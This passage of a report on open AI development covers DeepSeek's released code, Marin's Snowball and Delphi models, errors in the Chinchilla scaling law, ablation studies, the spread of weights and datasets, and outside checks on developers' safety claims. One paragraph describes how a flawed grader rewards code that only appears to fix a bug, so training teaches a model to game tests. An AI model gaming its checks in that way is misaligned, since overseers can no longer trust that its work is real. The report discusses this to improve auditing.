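Gensyn has kept the library that performs the exact arithmetic proprietary, so auditors have to trust it or write their own. The audit also covers only pretraining. Still, publishing data can't prove that the published dataset is complete. An exact audit of every step would settle that for pretraining, but only if the developer had used this kind of software from the start.

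### DeepSeek's infrastructure code

Code helps more people build and run models when it saves them months of engineering. In the last week of February 2025, DeepSeek published several of the low-level programs behind its V3 and R1 models:

- **FlashMLA** speeds up attention, the calculation that relates each token to earlier ones.
- **DeepEP** moves data between GPUs in mixture-of-experts models.
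- **DeepGEMM** multiplies matrices using 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than longer ones.
- **DualPipe** schedules training so that GPUs spend less time waiting for one another.
- **3FS** is a file system that supplies data to large clusters.

The developers of vLLM and SGLang, two open inference programs, adopted several of these components. In May 2025 SGLang's developers used DeepEP and DeepGEMM to run DeepSeek's model on 96 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and nearly matched the speed DeepSeek had reported for its own service. Other companies could then sell access to the model at a competitive price, which had not been easy with the weights alone.

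This spread the use of DeepSeek's models more than it spread the ability to build new ones, because DeepSeek kept its training data and full training program private. Its documentation has also become less detailed. Islam and Zaman score releases out of 24 for what they disclose about pretraining, and DeepSeek's score fell from 6 for its early models to 3 for its latest.

Complete training code can help builders more. *Instella* (Liu, Wu et al., 2025) describes how the chip maker AMD adapted Ai2's OLMo code to its own processors. Using 128 of them and mostly public data, AMD trained a 3-billion-parameter model that beat earlier fully open models of similar size. A group without AMD's engineers and chips would have gained much less from the code.

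Open code also has to work with the rest of a team's software. Marin uses JAX, a programming framework from Google. Huxiu reports that the team found no mature JAX software for splitting a mixture-of-experts model across GPUs, so it wrote its own, even though DeepSeek had published DeepEP more than a year earlier. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that Marin also built its own scheduler, Iris, to share work among computers around the world.

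### Snowball and the shortage of practice tasks

Marin's Snowball model is a good test of what a team can do with open post-training software. Open Athena, the laboratory that runs Marin, released version 0.1 in October 2026. The model uses about 2 billion of its 67 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. The public record of its development is on GitHub and Discord, according to Feuer, who worked on its post-training. Open Athena promised a full technical report for November but does not appear to have published it by early December.

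The team started from SkyRL, an open program for reinforcement learning, and Harbor, which runs AI agents on tasks. It combined them into one system for everything from training models to imitate example answers to testing agents, and published the code with the rest of Marin's. It then made more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball and recorded the data, code and decisions behind each. The released model came from 14 of these versions, through a mix of further training and merging weights. Researchers outside Open Athena and Stanford made substantial contributions to Marin for the first time, including work on the reinforcement learning software.

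In Open Athena's tests, Snowball had an average rank of 8.13 among similar models, slightly better than 8.93 for OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the difference was far from statistically significant. When the team adjusted for the computing used in training, Snowball had the best average rank, 5.18, compared with 8.29 for gpt-oss-20b. Snowball's lead over the second-best model was not significant either, and Feuer warns that this kind of adjustment is immature.

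Feuer found that open reinforcement learning software is less developed than what frontier laboratories use, and that there is very little good public data to train on. Other new laboratories buy private datasets and hire large teams to build their own software, and sometimes release a weaker version of it. The Snowball team could improve the software, but the shortage of data is harder to fix.

Hall explains that a training task needs an environment for the model to act in, such as a copy of a program with a bug. It also needs a goal, tools, and a grader that decides whether the model succeeded. Public software projects seem to provide all of these, but most of their material can't be turned into usable tasks. SWE-bench, a well-known programming test, began with about 90,000 proposed code changes. Only 11,407 had a clear goal and a test, and only 2,294 of those would run. OpenAI later paid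 93 programmers to check 1,699 of the tasks, and they flagged more than two thirds as flawed. OpenAI kept 500, and a later audit found that about a sixth of those were also broken.

A faulty grader does more damage in training than in a test, because the model learns from every wrong mark. If a grader accepts programs that only appear to fix a bug, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write such programs. Outsiders could find this fault by reading the grader's code, but not by examining the weights, so published tasks and graders would be useful for safety as well as for building models.

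AI may ease the shortage. *CodeMidas* (Luo, 2026) describes agents that read existing programs, write tasks based on them, and test each task by running the original code. The agents produced 5,545 tasks from 3,185 public codebases, and training on these tasks improved a model's results on all five benchmarks tested. The method needs no record of past bugs or fixes, so it can draw on far more software than SWE-bench did. But it will help teams like Marin only if developers publish the tasks or the software that makes them.

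Even with enough tasks, reinforcement learning is expensive. RadixArk's *DaisyRose-27B* (2026) describes training a Qwen model with the company's Miles software on just 1,200 tasks. The run took 18 days on 144 GPUs, which would cost about $124,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. It raised the model's score on a difficult computer-use test from 5.6% to 12.0%. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, cites an estimate that post-training grew from 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. One reason is that tasks have become longer. At Microsoft, the median attempt at a software engineering task takes 93 minutes, and a training run needs many attempts.

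## Scaling laws, ablations and training records as process knowledge

A developer can usually afford only one full-size pretraining run, so it settles most questions beforehand with experiments on much smaller models. It can record some of what it learns in a formula or a log, but the rest stays with the people who did the work.

### From small runs to a large one

Choosing a recipe usually takes four steps:

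1. Train many small models, varying their size and the amount of text.
2. Fit a formula, the scaling law, to their results.
3. Use the formula to choose a model size and an amount of text for the full budget, and to forecast the result.
4. Commit to the full run and compare it with the forecast as it goes.

The third step is a budgeting problem. The same computing can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more, and Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, treats dividing it well as the core purpose of a scaling law. The best-known formula comes from a DeepMind team, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

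L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people's writing is partly unpredictable.
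- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

Researchers find A, B, E, α and β by fitting the formula to their small runs. With both exponents near 0.35, doubling the parameters shrinks the second term by about a fifth, and doubling the text shrinks the third by about the same fraction.

Training takes roughly C = 6ND operations. For a fixed C, the best split is the one where a little more computing would help equally whether it went on size or on text. For this formula, that happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, which gives

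N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

and D is then C/(6N).

### The error in the Chinchilla formula

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and others, advised developers with ten times the computing power to make their model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers built ever larger models, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion, but kept training them on about 300 billion tokens.

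Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, 5.76 × 10²³ operations, but made it a quarter of the size and used over four times the text. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on most tests and scored 67.5% on MMLU, over 7 points higher than Gopher.

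The two teams disagreed partly because of the learning rate, which sets how far each step of training adjusts the weights. Developers lower it gradually, and the final loss is best when the decline lasts as long as the run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less text look less effective than it was. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* calls this the one real mistake in otherwise near-optimal settings. The mistake lasted two years, and it spread because the advice was public. Publishing process knowledge can therefore spread errors as well as improvements.

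The 2022 paper had an error of its own. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways, and the third, the formula, disagreed with the other two. Nobody outside DeepMind could refit the formula without first recovering the data, because the paper showed the results of the runs only as dots on a chart. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did this in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They saved the chart in a format that stores each dot's position and colour, read the model size and computing from the position, and converted the colour to a loss. The chart had 256 shades, which limited the accuracy of the loss to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and set aside five that had used very little text for their size.

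The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues described 90% of the runs better than the published formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early because the DeepMind team averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which one of the DeepMind authors confirmed. The team had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which raises the third term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded values in comments that the DeepMind team had left in the paper's source file.

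The table applies each set of coefficients to Gopher's budget.

| | As printed in 2022 | Same fit, unrounded | Refit in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best model size (parameters) | 32 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Best amount of text (tokens) | 2.98 trillion | 2.38 trillion | 1.33 trillion |
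| Tokens per parameter | 93 | 59 | 18 |

For the refit, αA/βB is 0.220, so G is 0.120. C/6 is 9.6 × 10²², and raising it to the power 0.513 gives about 6.0 × 10¹¹. Multiplying that by G gives 72 billion parameters. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, close to the refit's ratio, because it had relied on its other two methods.

Following the printed coefficients would have wasted some computing, but not a disastrous amount. By the refitted formula, a well-proportioned model could match the loss of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 2.98 trillion tokens with about 20% less training computing, though the 32-billion-parameter model would be cheaper to run. The error did more harm to researchers who had used the coefficients to explain why scaling laws exist or to calculate how to divide spending between training and running a model.

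DeepMind could have let anyone find the error in 2022 by publishing a table of about 400 rows, without releasing any weights, training text or code. Other details of the paper are still ambiguous. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts can be read in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2%. That is small compared with the fivefold difference between 93 and 18.

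Even a correct fit leaves a lot of room for judgement. For runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could only narrow the best ratio to between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter. Developers now deliberately go far beyond that range because a small model trained for longer costs less to run. Ai2 trained its 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on about 850 tokens per parameter.

### What small experiments can and can't predict

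Developers can use a scaling law to decide how much text to use, but not which text. To choose the text, they rely on ablations, such as training one model with Reddit posts and another without them to see whether the posts help.

For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models at Ai2 to make comparisons of this kind. They used 25 data recipes. Some were versions of Dolma, an earlier Ai2 dataset, without Reddit, without code, without both code and mathematics, or without a collection of instruction examples. The others were public datasets and mixtures. They trained models on each recipe at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size.

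This let the team check whether small experiments pick the right data. The 25 recipes make 300 pairs. For about 80% of them, ranking the recipes with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which recipe would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model, using roughly 2% of the computing per model. Guessing would be right for 50%. In the other 60 or so pairs, a developer who trusted the small models would have chosen the worse data, though in many of those the two recipes probably performed about equally well, so the wrong choice would do little harm.

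Eight methods of fitting scaling laws to models of several small sizes did no better with the same amount of compute. This is consistent with the success of the loss formula, because a law can predict each recipe's result to within a few per cent and still put two similar recipes in the wrong order.

The amount of computing needed for a prediction depended heavily on the test. The team could predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the computing that some other tests needed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only the nearly finished large models gave a useful signal. Small models often get a hard question wrong even while they are improving at it, so measuring the probability they give to the right answer helps more than counting correct answers. Using measures of this kind, the team could predict more than 80% of comparisons on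 five well-known tests, including MMLU and the programming test HumanEval, with 0.01% of the computing.

Random variation between runs is another problem. For some recipes, the standard deviation between seeds was up to 2 points on most tests, even at the largest size. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a single ablation that shows a gain of one point is very weak evidence. Readers cannot judge a published gain unless the developer also reports how many times it repeated the run.

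Ablations can also measure how much a method reduces the training budget needed. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, compared ways of ordering the training text for a low-cost model trained at Tsinghua University. From the same checkpoint, they trained on the same 960 billion tokens either in random order or with the better-rated text last. Random order would have needed 1.65 times the budget to match the second version. Averaging several late checkpoints as well raised the figure to 2.40. An outsider with only the final weights could not have known that the order of the text mattered.

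DataDecide's largest models are tiny by current standards, so its rankings may not hold at frontier scale.

### Delphi's public forecasts

In May 2026 Marin released Delphi, a suite of models for studying scaling laws. The model card for one of them, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, describes the suite's three parts: a recipe that turns a computing budget into a model's settings, models trained from that recipe, and a law for predicting the larger models from the smaller ones. Marin published its forecast for the largest model before training it. The model had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens, and its final loss came within 0.2% of the forecast. The experiments behind the forecast used 1/300 as much computing as the training run.

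A forecast is much stronger evidence if it is published before the result is known. A team that fits a curve afterward can try several formulas and report only the one that worked, and readers of many scaling-law papers could not tell if this had happened.

Loss forecasts seem more precise than they are, because most of the loss is E, which no training can remove. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a run of 10²³ operations that ended 1% above its forecast would only match a good run with 40% less computing. A 0.2% miss would be equivalent to about 10% less computing. These conversions are rough because Marin's data differs from DeepMind's, but they suggest that Delphi's forecast was very good, and that the "within 1%" Hall reports for a later 129-billion-parameter model was respectable but less precise than it seems.

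Delphi also forecast scores on MMLU, HumanEval and the mathematics test GSM8K. It first predicted the probability the model would assign to correct answers, then used other developers' models to convert this into a test score. Below about 10²¹ operations, test scores stay close to chance, so they would have been useless for fitting a curve.

The release includes models with little practical use. The one on the card has 6.7 billion parameters but was trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter, and had 47 downloads in a month. Marin trained it because finding the best ratio with a fitted curve requires some models with too few tokens per parameter and some with too many. The team also published the numbers behind every chart and linked each row to the log of the run that produced it, so other researchers won't have to reconstruct Delphi's data from the colours of dots on a chart.

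A related study, *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), released 255 models trained on three datasets at matched compute budgets. Outsiders can use these models to test whether a scaling law fitted to one kind of text holds for another, which they can't do with a suite trained on a single data mixture.

### Logbooks, playbooks and live experiment logs

Developers have published records of their decisions in several forms.

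| Record | When the team writes it | What it is best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's OPT logbook | During the run | Failures and what engineers did about them | Says little about choices made before the run |
| Hugging Face's *Smol Training Playbook* | After the run | Explaining reasons to people who want to train a model | Hindsight makes decisions look tidier than they were |
| Marin's public experiment log | Before, during and after | Checking claims, including failed ideas | Too large for most people to read |

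In his lecture, Lambert links to the OPT logbook as part of what made OPT useful for research. The logbook covers the training of the 175-billion-parameter model in late 2021, when hardware failures forced Meta's engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. It shows teams planning their first large run that they need to allow time for interruptions.

The *Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is closer to a textbook. It explains how Hugging Face chose the design of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, and which ablations supported each choice. It also describes a mistake that a report on only the successful run would have left out. About a trillion tokens into training, the team noticed that the model was doing worse than it should, traced the fault to groups of processors that had started from the same random numbers, and restarted the run.

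Marin's researchers work in public from the start. They open a GitHub page for an experiment and add the code and results as they arrive. For Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, the team published the architecture, data and predicted loss, and let anyone watch the training live. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the team also committed in advance to a score on Paloma, a standard test of how well models predict text. Feuer notes that the public record of Snowball's post-training shows that most versions of the model got worse on at least some tests, which a list of final scores would not show.

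Some of this knowledge can be written as a formula. Dial gives a formula for the learning rate of Marin's large model, based on its width, the number of training tokens and the batch size. With everything else fixed, doubling the tokens lowers the learning rate by about 21%. A competent outsider can apply the formula to another model of the same design without understanding where it came from.

The skill of noticing that something is wrong is harder to write down. Before the large run, Dial worried most about problems that nobody had thought to look for, so he spent the preceding month using the hardware as much as possible and looking through large numbers of charts. In about one run in ten, one fault made part of the model collapse on about one step in 10,000. Another fault was invisible at the planned settings, where the largest spike in one training signal was about six times the typical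 value, which looked fine. Raising a learning rate by 20% increased the largest spike to about 60 times the typical value, and raising it by 40% increased it to about 700 times. The team then changed how it trained that part of the model.

Anyone can now read about those faults and avoid them. The records are less useful for finding new faults, because readers can't learn from them which of several hundred charts to examine closely. Experienced people also make choices that they never turn into rules. Even in DataDecide, where software set most of the options automatically, Ai2's developers picked the number of layers and the width of each model by hand.

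Deadlines also require judgement. Marin received its processors on 15 July and wanted a model by December. Each week the team asked whether it would get a better model by starting training at once or by spending another week making the software faster. Dial also avoided untested designs because two earlier runs had gone smoothly, and a big departure would have made that evidence less relevant. A team with more time or a different aim could reasonably make different choices from the same records.

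### How much of AI progress comes from methods

The cost of finding a recipe gives some idea of what a published one is worth. Hugging Face used 161,280 GPU-hours on ablations, debugging and the failed start of SmolLM3, compared with 276,480 for the main run. Frontier laboratories probably devote a larger share of their computing to experiments. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, most of it on experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of released models. Someone who receives a recipe avoids much of that spending, though they may still have to adapt it to their own hardware.

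Another approach is to measure how quickly the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls. People usually call this decline algorithmic progress, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the name is misleading because the gains also come from better data.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls vary widely. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the standard earlier estimate was that the pretraining compute needed fell by a factor of about 3 each year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a single scale, estimates a factor of about 6. The MIRI post estimates 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025, including post-training. It looks at the model that reaches a level of ability with the least compute, though other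 models may have reached that level already. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because a follower can train on the leader's answers, so the higher figures reflect the progress of followers more than that of the frontier.

Frontier developers also credit methods for most of the progress. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, cites Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, often far fewer. *My picture of the present in AI* offers a guess that algorithmic progress accounts for perhaps 60 to 80% of all AI progress.

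Kaplan is in a good position to know, and McCandlish's figure fits his claim. But Anthropic has not published a breakdown that would let outsiders separate the effects of better architectures, data and reinforcement learning. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since laboratories need it for the experiments that produce new methods.

Outsiders can measure how much of the progress in public methods comes from data and how much from model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on different combinations of published model recipes and public datasets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two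 gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year.

That is less than any of the estimates above, and the experiment's small scale is a likely reason. Patel and Han think model research contributed mainly by making very large runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, and a tiny run can't show that benefit. They also suspect that clean data matters less for large models, which have room to learn from messy text. So the 12-to-3.7 split probably exaggerates the importance of data for frontier models.

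If it is even roughly right for small models, much of what people call algorithmic progress reaches other developers as a dataset they can download, without having to repeat the experiments that shaped it. Process knowledge matters more to a team that wants to improve on the dataset or train at a scale where things break. That knowledge may also become easier to rediscover. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers with enough compute could find many past improvements in data by running ablations.

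### Checking safety claims against training records

Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model that are equally safe, tests each one and releases the version with the highest safety score. If chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will on average score 3.7 points above its true level. Someone with the weights could discover this by running a new test. Someone with a complete log could also see the reason, because the log would list the 19 other versions, and could check whether the developer changed the test after seeing the results. Feuer's team published its rules for testing Snowball so that outsiders could audit its claims in this way.

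Ablation records are most useful for checking claims about why a safeguard works. A developer might say that filtering its training data removed dangerous knowledge without making the model less capable. To judge that claim, outsiders need to know how large the test models were, how many random seeds the team used and whether any version of the filter failed. The records don't replace tests of the released model, because a developer can leave experiments out of them.

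Forecasts help test a different claim, that a developer can predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Marin's public predictions show that loss is fairly predictable, but they are much weaker evidence that developers can predict dangerous abilities that small models may not show.

Frontier laboratories have recently begun to publish a little of this kind of evidence. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only once they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's curve, which includes three models the company had not released.

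Within two days, outsiders had used OpenAI's figures to estimate how quickly pretraining loss was falling. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. This matters to anyone judging how much time there is to prepare for more capable models.

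The acceleration could have come from more computing, better methods or different data, and a loss curve alone can't distinguish between them. OpenAI also measured the loss on a private sample of its own code, so nobody else can repeat the measurement, and a model trained on more code might improve more on that sample than on other text. Loss is also measured before reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would miss any abilities that stage adds. If OpenAI published the computing used for each model and the scaling law it had fitted beforehand, outsiders could see whether the new models did better than that law predicted or just used more computing.

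Companies have a reason to withhold those details, since they could help competitors. This concern limited what METR could publish in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access and let it publish its main conclusions about risk, but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to say where it had relied on redacted material, so readers know how large the gap is but can't examine the evidence. According to METR, much of that evidence was also open to more than one interpretation, which makes a second opinion more valuable.

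Summary figures would reveal less to competitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations to monitor such figures from inside. Unlike the public, they could compare published figures with internal records, but they would need permission to share the methods behind those figures.

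## Which ingredients spread the ability to build AI

Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment because it might help other AI developers. How much an ingredient helps depends on whether its recipient wants to use an existing model, adapt one, or build a new one, because each requires different things. Diffusion is the spread of any of these abilities to more people and organisations.

| Goal | What it requires | What makes it easier |
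|---|---|---|
| Use a model | Weights and inference software, or a paid service | Compressed copies that run on cheaper machines |
| Adapt a model | Weights, training software, and examples or practice tasks | Published post-training data and recipes |
| Build a new model | Training data, training software and a lot of computing power | Process knowledge, and text written by existing models |

Releasing only a model's weights helps people who use or adapt models a great deal, but it helps people who want to build one much less. Customers may not notice whether a company built its model or adapted someone else's. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* notes that Composer, the model in the Cursor coding tool, is a fine-tuned version of a large Chinese open-weight model. Cursor's maker got its own product without paying for pretraining, but it depends on another developer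 to release the next base model.

### Downloads and derivatives

Weights have spread quickly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Total downloads were six times the total a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen alone had 942 million, about twice as many as Meta's Llama.

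People have also made many derivatives of these models by fine-tuning or otherwise altering them. Of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand tracked in February 2026, 69% started from Qwen, up from 1% in January 2024. Hugging Face's summer survey, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives and 180 to 210 new ones a day. *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the total had passed 170,000 by 30 November, when the autumn survey, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), came out.

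These counts are rough. Hugging Face records a download each time someone requests a model's files, so a program that fetches a small model for every automated test adds many downloads, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves a million customers adds one. In August Alibaba put the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 300,000, as Fortune (2026) reports, about twice Hugging Face's figure from the same month. Most models also get very few downloads. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of the summer survey, reports that 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face had 99.2% of the downloads. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters had 83% of downloads, and those with over 100 billion had 1%.

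Surveys and usage records give a better idea of what people do with the files. In a survey for Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, blames poor tools rather than poor models. That is plausible, since a company that sells a closed model also runs it, updates it and supports its customers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, eight of the ten most used models in August had open weights. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, since they chose a service that makes it easy to switch models.

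Almost all of this evidence concerns weights. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the OSI's definition requires. Ai2's models had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026. Qwen gained about 617 million in the six months to the end of February, more than 40 times as many in less time. One fully open model, the 160-million-parameter Pythia, was among the ten most downloaded models under a billion parameters in May 2026, though automated tests may account for much of its 13.4 million downloads. Most people who pick a model evidently don't need its training data, or don't need it enough to accept a weaker model.

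### Datasets in other developers' models

The datasets developers say they trained on are better evidence of how many people can build a model than the number of times weights are downloaded. Two of the best-known datasets are Dolma, from Ai2, and FineWeb, Hugging Face's filtered selection of web pages.

AMD trained Instella mostly on data that others had published. Liu and colleagues took 4.07 trillion tokens, nearly all of the model's pretraining text, from a mixture Ai2 had released for an earlier model. The mixture combined Dolma with DCLM, another public web dataset. To teach a later version to handle long documents, they used a mixture that was one fifth FineWeb and its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu. They also used Ai2's preference pairs and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. AMD's own addition to pretraining was 28.5 million tokens of mathematics problems, less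 than 0.001% of the total. Reusing published data left AMD's engineers free to work on the company's priority, getting the training to run well on its own chips.

Unlike weights, a dataset doesn't commit builders to a particular architecture or model size. Marin, Ai2 and FAIR, for example, used other organisations' datasets for very different models. Reuse also spreads mistakes, such as the old copies of Wikipedia that survive in many web collections. It is unknown how much open-weight developers such as Alibaba use these datasets, because they don't publish a full list of their sources.

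### Puro-2B and the cost of a small model

Puro-2B, which a team at Tsinghua University released in August 2026, shows how far published ingredients can reduce the cost of building a model. The team used RTX 5090s, which are consumer graphics cards, and aimed to match Alibaba's 2024 model Qwen2-1.5B for less than $5,090. It met the target with a two-phase training run.

| Phase | Cards | Days | Tokens | Card-hours | Cost |
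|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 10.4 | 439 billion | 6,009 | $1,840 |
| 2 | 96 | 3.6 | 480 billion | 8,253 | $2,530 |
| Total | | 14.0 | 919 billion | 14,262 | $4,370 |

Luo and colleagues also ran a longer second phase, in which they put the better text last and averaged several checkpoints. This raised the cost to $6,890 and produced their best model. They compared both versions with other small models on 15 tests of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge.

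| Model | Data published? | Parameters | Estimated pretraining cost | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B, cheaper run | Yes | 2 billion | $4,400 | 55.5 |
| Puro-2B, best run | Yes | 2 billion | $6,900 | 57.8 |
| Instella-3B | Yes | 3 billion | $100,000 | 55.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Yes | 3 billion | $719,000 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | No | 1.5 billion | $84,000 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 1.5 billion | $217,000 | 60.7 |
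| Qwen3-1.7B | No | 1.7 billion | $479,000 | 65.3 |

The cheaper Puro-2B beat its target by 0.4 points. It was ahead on reasoning and knowledge but behind on mathematics and code. The team did not check all the training text for test questions, so contamination could explain a lead that small.

The 19-fold cost gap between Puro-2B and Qwen2-1.5B shrinks to about sixfold when both runs are priced as if on H100s, the data-centre chip Luo and colleagues assume for Qwen2-1.5B. They price an H100 at $3.25 an hour, but their own cards at just under 31 cents an hour, by spreading the cost of hardware and electricity over five years. Training Puro-2B took about 1.1 × 10²² operations (six per parameter per token, for 2 billion parameters and 919 billion tokens). An H100 running at 70% of its peak speed, the rate they assume for Qwen2-1.5B, would take about 4,400 hours to do this, at a cost of roughly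 $14,000.

The price also covers only the final run, not data preparation, failed attempts, post-training or salaries. An investment firm provided the computing for free. To choose the data, the team trained a small model on each of at least 39 text samples and compared the results. By the same rule of six operations, those experiments used about 13% as much computing as the cheaper run, and anyone who follows the published recipe can skip them.

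Nearly everything else in Puro-2B came from earlier releases. Nvidia's datasets made up about 55% of its 1.38-trillion-token pool, and FineWeb-Edu supplied another 60 billion tokens. The architecture was Qwen3's with one small change, and the training program was a modified version of Nvidia's Megatron. The method for training with 8-bit numbers came from DeepSeek's report on V3 and cut the card-hours needed by about 25% in the team's tests. MuonH, a weight-update method from a June 2026 paper, cut the computing needed by about 16%.

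The researchers at Tsinghua needed DeepSeek's and Alibaba's papers for this work, not their weights. Open-weight developers therefore help others build models largely through the process knowledge they publish alongside the weights.

### Two different lags

People often summarise the state of open AI by how many months it trails closed AI. Mozilla's estimate uses METR's measure of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. The best closed model managed tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model did. The figure for closed models doubles about every 5.5 months, so the lag is

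5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

Epoch AI's index of many tests gives about four months, and Hugging Face's autumn survey gives two to five. The estimates agree fairly well, though they are based on many of the same models.

The lag depends on the task. The survey found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, beat Claude Fable 5 at designing web pages and cost $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5. On a test of professional work that Mozilla cites, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means judges would prefer its work about 63% of the time. All these comparisons leave out models that closed laboratories have built but not released, so they understate how far ahead those laboratories are.

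Fully open models trail open-weight models by more than open-weight models trail closed ones. Snowball was nine to fifteen months behind models of similar size, and Puro-2B matched a model about two years old. The lag between open-weight and closed models measures how long a customer has to wait to download an ability that is now only for sale. It reveals little about how many organisations could have built the model, because a handful of well-funded companies make the leading open-weight models and keep their data private. The lag between fully open and open-weight models comes closer to measuring what a team can build from public ingredients.

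Even that measure reflects both the quality of the ingredients and the size of the budget. SmolLM3, whose training data is public, scored slightly higher than Qwen3-1.7B in the Tsinghua team's tests, but it has nearly twice as many parameters and cost about 50% more to train. At this size, a team with enough money can apparently make up for most of what open-weight developers keep private. That may not be true of large models, which depend more on post-training tasks, few of which are public.

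Adding the two lags also wouldn't show how far fully open models trail closed ones, because the shorter lag compares the best models of any size, while Snowball's compares models of similar size. The best fully open model of any size is probably further behind the best open-weight one than Snowball's figure suggests. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model should allow a better comparison.

### Chips, frameworks and markets

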